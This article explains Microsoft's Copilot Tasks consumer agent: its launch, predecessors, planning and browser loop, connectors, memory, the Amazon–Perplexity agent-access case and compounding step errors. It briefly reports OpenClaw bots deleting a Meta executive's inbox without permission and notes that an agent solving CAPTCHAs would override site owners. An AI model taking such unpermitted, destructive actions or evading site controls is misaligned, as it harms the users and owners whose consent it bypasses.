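# Copilot Tasks: Microsoft's background agent for everyday digital chores

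## What Microsoft announced in February 2026

Copilot Tasks is an AI agent from Microsoft that does everyday digital chores, such as booking appointments, sorting email and watching websites for new listings. A user describes the chore in ordinary language. The agent then works on it using its own computer and browser in Microsoft's cloud, and reports back when it has finished. Copilot Tasks is part of the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The version for organisations is called Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has published little about how the agent works internally.

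Microsoft announced the agent on Thursday, 26 February 2026, in its launch post, *Copilot Tasks* (2026). It opened a research preview, an early release whose features and limits may change, to "a small group" of users, and everyone else could join a waitlist. Microsoft promised to let in more people over the following weeks and then hold a "broad launch". It gave no date for that launch, no price, and no figures for how often the agent finished a job in testing.

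Microsoft presented the release as the start of AI's second chapter, after chatbots. But ChatGPT and Google's Gemini already offered agents to paying consumers, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Brings Agentic AI to its Consumer Chatbot With New Copilot Tasks*.

Mustafa Suleyman, then Executive Vice President and CEO of Microsoft AI, described the product on X as "AI that talks less and does more" and said it needed no complicated setup or coding. Gairola (2026) reproduced his post in the Benzinga article *Just Ask For What You Need*. In its launch post, Microsoft also told users they would not have to configure "agents or MCPs". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, and setting up such connections by hand tends to put ordinary users off.

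Suleyman stopped running Copilot on 17 March, nineteen days after the launch, when Microsoft unified its consumer and commercial Copilot teams under Jacob Andreou, who had been running product and growth at Microsoft AI. The change freed Suleyman to concentrate on building new AI models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026). *Announcing Copilot leadership update* contains the messages that Suleyman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sent to staff that morning. In his message, Nadella cited Copilot Tasks and Copilot Cowork, a background agent for organisations that Microsoft had announced earlier that month, as signs that AI was moving from answering questions to "executing multi-step tasks with clear user control points".

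### Chatbots, agents and a few other terms

A chatbot asked for a plumber returns some names, perhaps with a draft message, and leaves the rest to the user. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal. In Microsoft's plumber example, it finds well-rated firms nearby, compares their quotes and books the best one. In *Microsoft Copilot Tasks Stops Talking and Starts Doing*, Dominik Tomicevic, chief executive of the graph technology company Memgraph, says that "most chatbots only describe what they would do", while systems like Copilot Tasks log into a browser and do it.

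This can also make mistakes more serious, because the agent may have sent an email before anyone notices the error, whereas a wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. Milan Parikh, a data architect at Cytel, told Barry that the hard part is knowing when to stop because something has gone wrong, and that most current systems do this badly.

Background work is work that the agent does on remote computers while the user does something else. Because the browser runs in the cloud, the job can continue with the user's laptop shut. Parikh called this level of autonomy "simply impractical" unless the agent runs separately from the user's own machine.

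Copilot Tasks relies on both computer use and connectors, according to Microsoft's support article *Using Copilot Tasks*. Computer use means that an AI model operates software as a person does, by reading the screen and then clicking, scrolling and typing. Website owners don't have to build anything special for the agent, though some block automated visitors. A connector is a link that the user authorises between Copilot and a service such as email, a calendar or cloud storage. It lets the agent get the user's messages or files directly from the service instead of finding them on a web page.

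### The advertised uses

Microsoft sorted the examples in its launch post into four groups. One from each gives the flavour:

- Recurring tasks: check for new rental listings nearby every Friday and book viewings.
- Document generation: turn a course syllabus into a study plan, with practice tests and time set aside before each exam.
- Shopping, services and appointments: watch used-car listings around the clock, contact dealers and book a test drive.
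- Logistics: reserve a ride to fit a flight, and change it if the flight is late.

Microsoft wrote that these uses emerged as its own people tried the product in their daily routines. The examples are still advertisements, and Microsoft included no results with them. The tasks also differ greatly in what the agent has to do. A study plan is a document and some calendar entries, and a poor one does little harm. The car search runs for days, involves messages to strangers and commits the user to turning up somewhere. Another of the logistics examples, rebooking a hotel when the price drops, involves the user's money. Microsoft said the agent would ask for consent before "meaningful actions" such as spending money or sending a message.

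Microsoft warned in a later support article that Tasks may not work well for advanced document layout or design, or on websites that restrict automated interaction. These limitations could affect some of the launch examples. One example was making a "polished slide deck" from the contents of a mailbox, and many of the shopping and logistics examples depend on commercial websites, whose owners decide whether to allow automated use.

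The support article also has simpler examples. Ordering pizza for the family tonight is what Microsoft calls a regular task, one that starts on request and runs once. A weekly email about how Microsoft's shares are performing is a scheduled task, which runs at a set time or repeats.

### Three earlier features called Copilot Actions

Copilot Tasks had predecessors, and Microsoft had given at least three of them the same name.

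Microsoft (2024) announced the earliest Copilot Actions, a feature of the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, at its Ignite conference on 19 November 2024. It was closer to a scheduled template than to an agent. An employee picked a ready-made prompt, filled in the blanks and set it to repeat. For example, it could summarise the day's action items each evening or collect colleagues' contributions to a Thursday newsletter. The feature began in private preview. Microsoft (2025) then notified administrators that an English-only release was scheduled for March 2025 in Targeted Release, the channel through which organisations can get new features early.

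On 11 April 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that it would remove the feature from Targeted Release, and advised users to turn off their recurring actions before 12 May. It explained that customers wanted to schedule their own prompts and were less interested in the ready-made ones. Microsoft therefore moved the scheduling into Scheduled Prompts, a function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Copilot Tasks can also repeat a job, but users write the request in their own words, and the agent can use a browser to carry it out. Microsoft described nothing like this for the 2024 feature.

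By the time of that notice, Microsoft had already reused the name. On 4 April 2025, as part of its fiftieth anniversary, it introduced Actions for the consumer Copilot in *Your AI Companion*. Users could ask it to book event tickets, reserve a table or send a friend a gift. Microsoft named ten launch partners, eight of them travel companies such as Booking.com, Expedia and Skyscanner, and said the feature would work with most other websites. The company's press materials for the anniversary never used the word "agent", according to Tech Brew's *Microsoft debuts more features for AI outside work* (2025), although Actions looked much like the agents Microsoft was selling to businesses. In the launch post for Copilot Tasks, Microsoft used the word only for the agents that users would not have to configure.

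Copilot Tasks is most closely related to the consumer version of Actions. According to Microsoft's product page, *Copilot Actions*, Copilot opened its own copy of the Edge browser on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running in the cloud. It clicked, scrolled and typed, and took screenshots to work out its next step. When a site required personal or payment details, Copilot asked the user for them or gave the user control of the browser. At first, only subscribers to the paid Copilot Pro plan in the United States could use Actions, through Copilot Labs, Microsoft's programme for experimental features.

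This version seems to have been limited to the browser. Microsoft described web errands that a user started one at a time from the chat window, with sample prompts like "order me a bouquet" or "find me a cheap flight". It described no schedules, connectors or finished documents.

On 16 October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced a version of Copilot Actions that would go beyond the browser and work on files stored on the user's PC. The post dates the web version to May 2025, a month after Microsoft announced it, possibly because subscribers first got it in May. The Windows version began to reach Windows Insiders, who test early builds of the system, on 17 November. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) suggested using it to sort holiday photos, tidy the Downloads folder, convert files and pull information out of a PDF. The rollout excluded the European Economic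 Area.

This agent worked in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, a separate Windows session on the same PC where the agent has its own desktop and user account. The setting that allows this was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Once it was on, the agent could get access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

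The Windows version of Actions also let the user do other things while it worked, without needing a remote computer, so Parikh's claim about the cloud seems a little too strong. But Microsoft listed as a known problem that the PC would not go to sleep while a Copilot Actions conversation was open. A task such as checking car listings at three in the morning is therefore easier to run on a remote computer.

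### Telling Tasks and Actions apart

Given this history, reviewers were understandably confused. Zac Bowden, a senior editor, wrote in Windows Central's *Copilot just launched a to‑do list that completes itself* that it was "not clear" how Tasks differed from Actions. He guessed that Tasks could do more behind the scenes, while Actions happened in front of the user.

The guess does not fit Microsoft's documents very well. The consumer version of Actions already ran on a remote machine, and Microsoft had used the phrase "behind the scenes" to describe it. The Windows version ran on a separate desktop from the user's. Microsoft did tell people to watch Actions closely, which somewhat defeats the purpose of background work, but it gives similar advice about Tasks, asking users to monitor a task closely in case a web page misleads the agent.

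Microsoft does not seem to have answered the question directly since, and its support article on Tasks never mentions Actions, so this comparison relies on the descriptions of the two products. Both navigate websites by clicking and typing in their own browsers, and both hand control to the user for sensitive steps. Tasks can also start at a set time, use connectors, create and edit files, and remember a user's preferences or important dates for later jobs. It therefore looks like the consumer version of Actions with a scheduler, connectors and document tools added. However, neither description covers the underlying models or code, so the two products may have little in common technically.

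The overlap now appears to be ending. In August 2026 Microsoft began moving accounts to an updated Copilot, and it announced in *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* that Copilot Labs and its experiments would close as each account moved. Microsoft does not name Actions there, but the consumer web and Windows versions of Actions were both Labs experiments, so they will presumably close too, at least in their current form. By the same month Microsoft was offering a preview of Copilot Cowork to people with personal accounts. The list of actions that need a user's approval in *Get started with Cowork* (2026) matches the list for Copilot Tasks almost word for word.

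## How a request becomes a plan and a finished task

In its launch post, Microsoft wrote little about how a request becomes a result, beyond that Copilot "plans and goes to work" and that the user can adjust or refine the job along the way. A later support article adds some detail about the middle of the process, but Microsoft has not explained how Copilot makes a plan or decides that a job is finished. The best guides to those parts are the usual design of AI agents and Microsoft's help page for the personal version of Copilot Cowork, which shares much of its wording with the support article.

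The table below sets what Microsoft documents beside what is likely, given how such agents generally work.

| Stage | Documented by Microsoft | Inferred from similar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user states a goal in natural language | Copilot adds background, such as today's date and saved preferences |
| Plan | Copilot plans the steps | An AI model writes a list of steps and revises it during the job |
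| Choice of means | Copilot may browse websites, create or edit files, or use authorised connectors | The model picks a tool for each step |
| Action | Copilot clicks, scrolls and types on websites, and works with connected services | The result of each action goes back to the model, which picks the next one |
| Check | Users should review the outcome; no description of Copilot checking its own work | The model compares the latest page or file with the goal |
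| Progress | The user can see the steps, websites and actions, and sometimes intermediate results | |
| Delivery | Copilot delivers a result for review | The model writes the closing report from its own record of the job |

### Planning, acting and checking

Most agents run in a loop. The software sends an AI model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of the job so far. The model returns one action, such as searching the inbox for today's messages. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and requests the next action. This repeats until the model reports that it has met the goal or needs something from the user. In this design, the plan is text that the model wrote near the start and can rewrite when a step fails.

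Jez Corden similarly wrote in Windows Central's *This new Microsoft Copilot feature might actually make it ... good?* that Tasks would create step-by-step prompts to itself. However, Corden was telling readers how to join the waiting list and discussing what the feature might do "if it worked as advertised", so this isn't a firsthand account of its planning.

Users can follow the steps as the agent takes them, but Microsoft doesn't promise to show the whole plan beforehand. Users may therefore not notice an early misunderstanding, such as a search for plumbers in the wrong Portland, until the job is under way. Copilot may pause to ask for missing information. Microsoft is more specific about Cowork, which can ask a clarifying question and offer a set of answers. The user can choose one or skip the question and let Cowork carry on.

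Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot chooses its tools for each job. For example, it could get a user's email through a connector or by opening the mail website in its browser. A connector is usually better because it returns the sender, date and text of each message in labelled fields. The browser is the obvious choice for a local plumber's website because Copilot has no connector for it. Many jobs require Copilot to use both and then create a file.

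Microsoft discloses less about checking than about any other stage. An agent can fairly easily confirm that an action happened, since a calendar service will normally return the new entry, but confirming that the action was right is harder. If a model misreads a date, it will probably not notice the error in the calendar entry it creates. Parikh told Barry that a job can also look successful when it has failed because a website's checkout page changed or the agent skipped a confirmation step.

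The closing summary is the user's main chance to catch such errors. According to Barry, Copilot Tasks summarizes its activity after each job. Parikh's example of a useless summary was "subscription managed", which doesn't tell the user what the agent did or how to reverse it. Even a detailed summary will repeat the model's mistakes if the same model did the work and wrote the summary. Links to the original email or listing would help more, because the user could check the summary against them.

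### Schedules and controls

Regular and scheduled tasks both appear in Copilot's Tasks view, where the user can follow progress, pause or stop a task, edit its schedule or delete it. The user stops a running task with what Microsoft calls the "interrupt message button". Stopping a task doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages to car dealers.

It is less clear what happens to a half-finished job in Tasks after a pause. According to Microsoft's documentation for Cowork, users can pause a job immediately or after the current step, and Cowork later continues from where it stopped. They can also send Cowork a message while it works, and it will adjust its approach. The launch post's promise that users can "adjust or refine" suggests something similar for Tasks, but Microsoft doesn't explain how to do it.

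Ten days before the launch, TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests Researcher and Analyst agents in Copilot Tasks* (2026) reported that unreleased builds of Copilot had separate entries for new and scheduled tasks. A scheduled task could run once, daily, weekly or monthly. Microsoft's own examples of recurring tasks are an email review every evening, a search for rental listings every Friday and a briefing on Monday mornings.

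Two of the launch examples fit less well because they depend on events. One rebooks a hotel when the price drops, and the other contacts a dealer when a suitable car appears. Pureinfotech's *Copilot Tasks pushes Microsoft's AI beyond chat and into real work* treated this as a separate way of running, in which a task stays active until a condition is met. Microsoft's support article has no such category. The agent most likely checks the website at intervals. If so, the interval matters, because a daily check is fine for a hotel stay two months away, but a cheap used car can sell within hours. Microsoft has not said how often the agent checks, even though it advertised the car search as running "24/7".

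A scheduled task also has to run when nobody is there to answer questions, so Copilot may ask for the approvals it needs while the user is setting up the task.

### How memory carries over

Copilot may save what Microsoft calls task-specific memory, such as the user's preferences or important dates, for use in later tasks. Suppose someone looking for a flat rejects every ground-floor flat from the first Friday's search. If Copilot saves that preference, the next search can leave out ground-floor flats.

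Microsoft doesn't describe how memory works in Tasks. In most agents, the software stores short notes and adds them to the model's instructions when they seem relevant, without changing the model itself. If Tasks works this way, a note is accurate only if the model correctly interpreted what the user meant. For example, when a user turns down a ground-floor flat because of its damp walls, Tasks might record a dislike of ground-floor flats and stop suggesting them, and the user would have little reason to notice.

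Recurring tasks need to carry over more than preferences from one run to the next. To report only new flats every Friday, the agent has to know which ones it has already reported. Microsoft says it saves each task's history so that users can review it, but doesn't say whether the agent uses that history on its next run.

Users can delete memory or turn it off. Microsoft mentions deleting memory separately from deleting a task, so deleting a task may not remove a wrong preference.

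### What "no setup" means

Somebody building an agent with a more technical tool usually has to choose a model, write standing instructions, connect the agent to other software, supply passwords or access keys, and decide what the agent may do without approval. Connecting the software is often the tedious part, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is meant to make it easier.

With MCP, a program called a server connects the AI application to a service such as a calendar. The server provides a list of tools, such as "find events" and "create event", with a description of each and the information it needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, then the server passes the request to the calendar and returns the result. Developers can write one server for a service and use it with many AI applications, but somebody still has to find or write the server, set up the application to connect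 to it, and give the server access to the right account.

The chat assistant in UiPath's software-testing product, for example, supports only custom MCP servers created in Orchestrator, another UiPath product. The user then configures them in the chat settings. In Microsoft's workplace Copilot, administrators handle much of this setup. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they can switch on MCP connectors for selected users and disable any that break company policy. The ready-made connectors include Canva, HubSpot and Google Calendar.

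Consumer Copilot instead has a short, fixed list of connectors for OneDrive, Outlook.com, Google Drive and Gmail, as well as the calendars and contacts that go with the two email services. Microsoft may well use MCP for some of these, as it does in the workplace version, but users don't need to know about it.

Users still have to connect their services to Copilot. Microsoft tells them to open the list of connectors in their Copilot profile, pick a service, sign in to it, choose an account and specify which data Copilot can access. They can also ask a question that needs a connector, such as what is on tomorrow's calendar, and Copilot will prompt them for permission to connect. If they sign in to Copilot with a personal Microsoft account, it must be the one they use for OneDrive or Outlook, or Copilot can't retrieve their content.

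These connectors are older than Tasks. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows connectors and document creation* (2025) introduced them to the Windows app in October 2025, initially for searches such as finding a friend's email address or last week's school notes. Tasks also uses them to make changes in the user's account, such as drafting emails and managing a calendar.

The fixed menu is also limited to consumer services, which excludes work mailboxes, and to the apps Microsoft has included. For anything else, the agent would have to use its browser, if the site allows that. "No setup" fairly describes the technical side, but the user still has to decide what the agent may see, and has to put into the request whatever a technical user would have put into the standing instructions.

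### Example: from syllabus to study plan

Microsoft has not published a record of the agent carrying out the syllabus example from its launch post, so the following steps are a reconstruction.

1. The student supplies the syllabus, or Copilot finds it through the OneDrive or Google Drive connector.
2. The model picks out the exam dates, topics and reading, and perhaps how much each exam counts towards the grade.
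3. Copilot reads the student's existing commitments through the Outlook.com or Google Calendar connector.
4. The model works backwards from each exam, dividing the topics among the free hours.
5. Copilot creates the study plan and the practice tests as files.
6. Copilot adds the study sessions to the calendar and reports back.

This task requires almost no browsing unless the syllabus is on a course website. It produces a plan, some tests and a set of calendar entries, all of which depend on the second step.

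Suppose a British syllabus gives an exam date as 04/03/2026, meaning 4 March, and the agent reads it the American way, as 3 April. It then schedules five two-hour study sessions in the week before 3 April, more than three weeks after the exam. The plan will look sensible because the topics, sessions and supposed exam date are consistent with one another. If Copilot also saves 3 April as an important date, the mistake could appear again in the student's Monday briefing.

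A good model will often avoid this mistake, since another date such as 25/03 would show that the day comes first. Real syllabuses can cause many other problems, such as exams listed as "week 7", dates in badly formatted tables, and finals whose dates the university announces later. A lecturer may also move an exam after the agent has finished. The study plan is a one-time task, so Copilot wouldn't check the syllabus again unless the student asked.

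Approval requests may not help much either, because private calendar entries aren't on Microsoft's list of actions that need the user's approval. The student's simplest protection is to ask for a list of exam dates, check it against the syllabus and only then ask for the rest.

The practice tests may contain reasonable questions about the subject but still miss what the lecturer taught. A syllabus usually lists topics and reading but not the content of the lectures, so the model has to fill in the rest from general knowledge. Adding lecture notes or past papers would probably improve the tests more than rewording the request.

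### Example: the nightly email review

Another example is a scheduled task that runs every evening. The user asks Copilot to find urgent emails, draft replies, and unsubscribe from promotional mail the user never opens. The task relies on the Outlook.com or Gmail connector.

At the chosen hour, Copilot would presumably fetch the messages received since the previous evening and use the model to identify the urgent ones. For each urgent message, the model would read the earlier messages in the conversation and draft a reply. A calendar connector would help if someone had proposed a meeting, and the model could use saved preferences to identify people whose messages always matter. In the morning, the user would have a list of urgent emails with drafts "ready to send".

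Bad drafts are mostly harmless as long as the user reads them. A reply might accept an invitation the user meant to refuse, or answer a question already settled by phone, but the user can correct or discard it. Overlooking an urgent email is worse. The report would contain only the messages the agent selected, so it wouldn't show that one was missing, and a user who relies on the report may have stopped reading the inbox. The user could catch such errors by asking Copilot to list the sender and subject of every email it left out as unimportant, though this would make the report longer.

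Errors add up when a task repeats, even if the error rate is low. If the agent sorted forty emails a night and got 99% right, it would misjudge about twelve a month. These numbers are only an illustration, as Microsoft has published no error rates. Tomicevic similarly warned Barry about rerunning tasks written in natural language, because inboxes and websites change and little errors "can quietly snowball into big mistakes" without continuous checks.

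Unsubscribing is riskier than drafting because it changes something outside the user's mailbox. Copilot has to check that the user never opens a sender's mail, and the unread marker is imperfect evidence because people read subject lines and notifications without opening the message. It then has to use an unsubscribe link, which may lead to a web page that requires the browser. An airline's promotions and flight alerts can come from similar addresses, and a careless choice on the airline's preferences page could stop both.

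Unsubscribing is much easier to reverse than deleting. Windows Central cited a case in which bots from OpenClaw, another agent product, deleted a Meta executive's entire email inbox without her permission. Microsoft's example doesn't ask the agent to delete anything. A cautious user could also have Copilot propose a weekly list of senders to unsubscribe from and limit the nightly task to the drafts.

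### The Auto, Researcher and Analyst modes

The builds that TestingCatalog examined before the launch also had a menu with three modes: Auto, Researcher and Analyst. Auto appeared to be a general agent that combined the browser control of Copilot Actions with in-depth research. Researcher and Analyst already existed in the workplace version, and Microsoft described them as reasoning agents "designed specifically for work". Researcher investigates a question across the web and the user's work files, and Analyst examines data by writing and running Python code.

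TestingCatalog tried some of these capabilities and thought the slides and web reports were notably good. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Testing Copilot Tasks With Built-in Researcher and Analyst Agents* repeated the story and credited TestingCatalog, so there is only one independent account of the menu.

There is no good evidence that the modes shipped as part of Tasks. Microsoft mentioned none of them in its launch post or its support article. In October 2026 Microsoft published a table of the AI features in its personal subscriptions that lists Researcher and Analyst as separate features and has no entry for Tasks. Some preview users may have seen the menu, and Copilot may choose between similar methods automatically, but Microsoft has confirmed neither.

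In November, Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced improvements to a feature called Auto. This is weak evidence of a connection with the earlier mode of that name, because "auto" is a common name for a default setting.

### The models behind Tasks

Microsoft has not named the AI model or models behind Copilot Tasks. The closest evidence is Microsoft's (2025) statement to users in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 powered Copilot for both free and paying customers. According to TestingCatalog, the workplace version of Researcher used OpenAI's deep research model, and the workplace version of Analyst used OpenAI's o3-mini. An OpenAI model is therefore a reasonable guess for Tasks in February 2026.

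This is only a guess, because Microsoft doesn't use OpenAI's models exclusively. Microsoft has been much more open about which models Copilot Cowork uses. Neowin's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing* reported that Cowork ran on Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, when it became generally available in June 2026. Customers in Microsoft's early-access programme could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead, and Microsoft was preparing a cheaper model of its own, Cowork 1, for everyday work.

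The following month Microsoft replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the preferred model in Cowork and several other workplace apps. Claude had been the default in some of those apps for only two months, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*.

If Microsoft changes the models behind Tasks as often, a scheduled task could start to behave differently even though its owner has changed nothing. A new model may classify different emails as urgent or interpret a vague request differently. It would probably be better overall, but an owner who checked the first few reports carefully and then stopped would not have checked any of the new model's work.

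## How the agent operates a web browser in the cloud

Copilot needs its browser for anything its few connectors don't cover, which includes nearly all the shopping and booking in Microsoft's launch examples. It operates the browser through a computer-use loop. The software takes a screenshot of the page, an AI model interprets it and picks an action, and the browser performs the action. The loop then repeats with a new screenshot.

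Microsoft says Copilot may take screenshots of pages "to understand and complete the task", but gives no further detail. The account below fills in the missing details based on how other computer-use systems work.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a table for four at a particular Italian restaurant on Friday at 7:30 pm. Microsoft hasn't published a recording of such a job, but it would probably go something like this.

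| What the screenshot shows | What the model picks |
|---|---|
| A booking site with a search box | Click the box and type the restaurant's name |
| Three branches of the restaurant | Click the one in the user's town |
| The branch's page, with the party size set to two | Open the menu and choose four |
| A calendar | Click Friday's date |
| Free tables at 7:15 and 8:00, but none at 7:30 | Choose 7:15, or ask the user |
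| A form for a name and phone number | Ask the user for approval, then fill in the form |
| A confirmation page | Report the booking |

Several of these rows take more than one action, and a real booking could easily need twenty.

The model usually specifies a click as a pair of coordinates, such as 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 380 from the top. In a small calendar, a miss of a few pixels can select Thursday instead of Friday. The next screenshot will show Thursday highlighted, so the model may detect the error.

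The model gets no information about the page between screenshots, however. If the software captures the page too early, the list of available tables may not have loaded, and the model could wrongly report that the restaurant is full. A cookie notice may also cover the button the model needs, and closing the notice takes an extra step.

Some agents use the page's accessibility tree along with the picture. This is a text outline of buttons and fields that browsers produce for blind users' screen-reading software. The outline would normally label Friday's button as Friday, so the agent wouldn't have to judge its position from the picture. It is less helpful on sites with badly labelled buttons. Microsoft hasn't said whether Copilot uses the accessibility tree.

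The predecessor of Tasks, the consumer version of Copilot Actions (also called Copilot Web Actions), showed the remote browser in the middle of the chat window with a list of steps beside it. Microsoft says users could replay the job afterwards, pausing or rewinding at any action. For Tasks, it says users "may be able to observe" a task as it runs, but it doesn't mention a replay, which would be especially useful for a job that ran overnight.

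### What changes on a remote computer

Because the browser runs in the cloud, Copilot can continue a booking while the user's laptop is off, but it can't reach files stored on the laptop. In one of the launch examples, Copilot tailors a CV to each new job listing. If the CV is on the laptop, the user first has to put it somewhere Copilot can reach, such as OneDrive.

This separation also limits the damage from a mistake. An agent on a remote machine can't delete photos on the user's hard disk, although it could still delete files in a connected cloud drive.

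Microsoft said that Web Actions couldn't use passwords saved in the user's local browser, and the same is probably true of Tasks. The user has to sign in to each website through the remote browser. If they allow it, Copilot can then use cookies to keep them signed in for up to 30 days. A weekly search on a site that requires an account might need a new sign-in about once a month, though banks and other sites with strict security end sessions much sooner.

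Some websites may also challenge the remote browser, because the visit would come from an unfamiliar device, probably at a data centre's network address. Many sites respond to such visits by asking for a security code or showing a puzzle. Prices and availability can depend on the visitor's apparent location. Microsoft hasn't said where its browsers run or whether their location matches the user's country.

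Microsoft also offers Browse with Copilot, an agent that works in the user's own browser. According to Microsoft, it operates a tab in Edge and marks that tab with a cursor icon so that the user can find it. Such an agent can normally use any site where the user is already signed in, but the computer has to stay on.

### When the user takes control

Taking control means operating the agent's remote browser directly. In 2025, TestingCatalog reported that Copilot Actions had a "Take Over" button that let the user move the mouse as if the remote desktop were their own. In Tasks, users can take control when the agent does something unexpected. Copilot may also ask them to take over if a site restricts automation, requires additional sign-in steps, or needs a person to complete a purchase or booking.

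Additional sign-in steps stop the agent because they depend on something it doesn't have, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Some sites show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Microsoft says that when Copilot Cowork encounters either one while working in the user's Edge browser, it brings the tab to the front and hands it back to the user. A capable model could probably solve many CAPTCHAs, but that would override the site owner's decision to admit only people.

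A booking that Microsoft advertises as background work may still need the user at the last step, when the agent hands over control. The handover works well if the user is at their desk, but otherwise the job has to wait, and a restaurant table for Friday evening may be gone by the time they return.

Microsoft says it may also block Copilot from whole categories of websites for safety and security reasons, and may require the user's approval for others, but its support article doesn't list them.

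### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Website owners have several ways to keep agents out. The traditional one is robots.txt, a file that names automated programs and lists the pages they should avoid. It works only for programs that identify themselves and follow it. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called the user-agent string, but an agent can send the same string as an ordinary browser, so the site has to look for other signs of automation. Microsoft doesn't say in its support article whether Copilot's browser identifies itself as an agent.

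Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In a letter to Perplexity the month before, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet was evading its attempts to identify the agent and appeared to be putting customers' data at risk. It also said the assistant made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

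In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against the assistant's use on Amazon, after indicating that the case was close. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold and then cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* and concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking laws because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

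Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't act autonomously, and that the assistant's actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it.

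Smith found that the law concerns a person who enters a computer system, and that the assistant is a tool, "not a person for statutory purposes". Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not alone count as entering Amazon's system. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary Comet users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. But the judges limited their decision to these two laws and the facts before them. They left open other kinds of claims and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

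Copilot Tasks runs its browser on Microsoft's computers, which contact websites without going through the user's computer. Comet differs on this point, which mattered a great deal to the judges. The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay "will pose greater risk". Neither Cooley nor the court discussed Copilot Tasks. Microsoft could still argue that its agent is only a tool and that the user is the visitor, but it couldn't rely on the ruling as comfortably as Perplexity can.

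Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. There seems to have been no ruling on that complaint.

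Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an agent from Meta, the evening before. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service, and Muse's users now saw a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent". Muse runs in a virtual machine, so its design is closer to that of Copilot Tasks than Comet's is. Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use, not on hacking law. It couldn't use robots.txt because Muse gave no name to put in the file, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026). Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in their requests to the site, as *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) explains.

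Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison seems fair for an app that advertises Amazon's shop as a feature, but less convincing for a general browser that visits Amazon because its user asked it to. Amazon also has a commercial interest, since it launched its own agentic products in 2025.

Whoever wins in court, a shop can still use technical measures to block an agent, and the user will then have to do the shopping. Copilot Tasks users may also carry some of the legal risk. Microsoft makes them responsible for what the agent does and forbids them to use it to violate "the rules of another system or service". Someone who sends Copilot to a shop that bans agents could therefore, probably without knowing it, break both the shop's terms and Microsoft's.

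### How errors accumulate

Even on a site that welcomes agents, a long series of steps gives the agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p^n*. For a booking with 20 steps:

- at 99% per step, 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82, so about 82% of bookings succeed;
- at 95% per step, 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, so about 36% succeed.

To complete 95% of such bookings, the agent would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right. If it got 99% of its steps right, it would complete a longer job of 100 steps only 37% of the time.

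Real agents depart from this formula, mainly because they can notice and correct mistakes. If the agent clicks Thursday instead of Friday, it can see the error in the next screenshot and click Friday. If it repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, the chance that a step ends up right is *p + (1 − p)c*. An agent that gets 95% of steps right at first and repairs four-fifths of its mistakes ends up with 99% of steps right, so it completes 82% of the 20-step bookings instead of 36%. The true gain would be somewhat smaller because repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong.

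The agent can't undo some mistakes. It can't unsend a message, and it may not be able to get a refund on a ticket. It may also miss a mistake because the page looks normal. If it picks the wrong branch of a restaurant, every later screenshot will look right, including the booking confirmation.

The steps are also not independent, because some websites are much harder for an agent than others. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of all websites and 90% right on the other half. Its average is 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step bookings, rather than the 36% expected if steps were independent. It finishes all the bookings on the easy sites and only 12% of those on the hard ones. People who book different restaurants could therefore have very different opinions of the same agent.

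### How well the best models do

Researchers commonly use the OSWorld benchmark to measure how well AI models operate a computer. The corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks, and the benchmark's team runs the tests under consistent conditions, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. The model uses an Ubuntu Linux desktop to complete tasks involving files, spreadsheets, creative software and settings. People score 72.4%, according to gentic.news.

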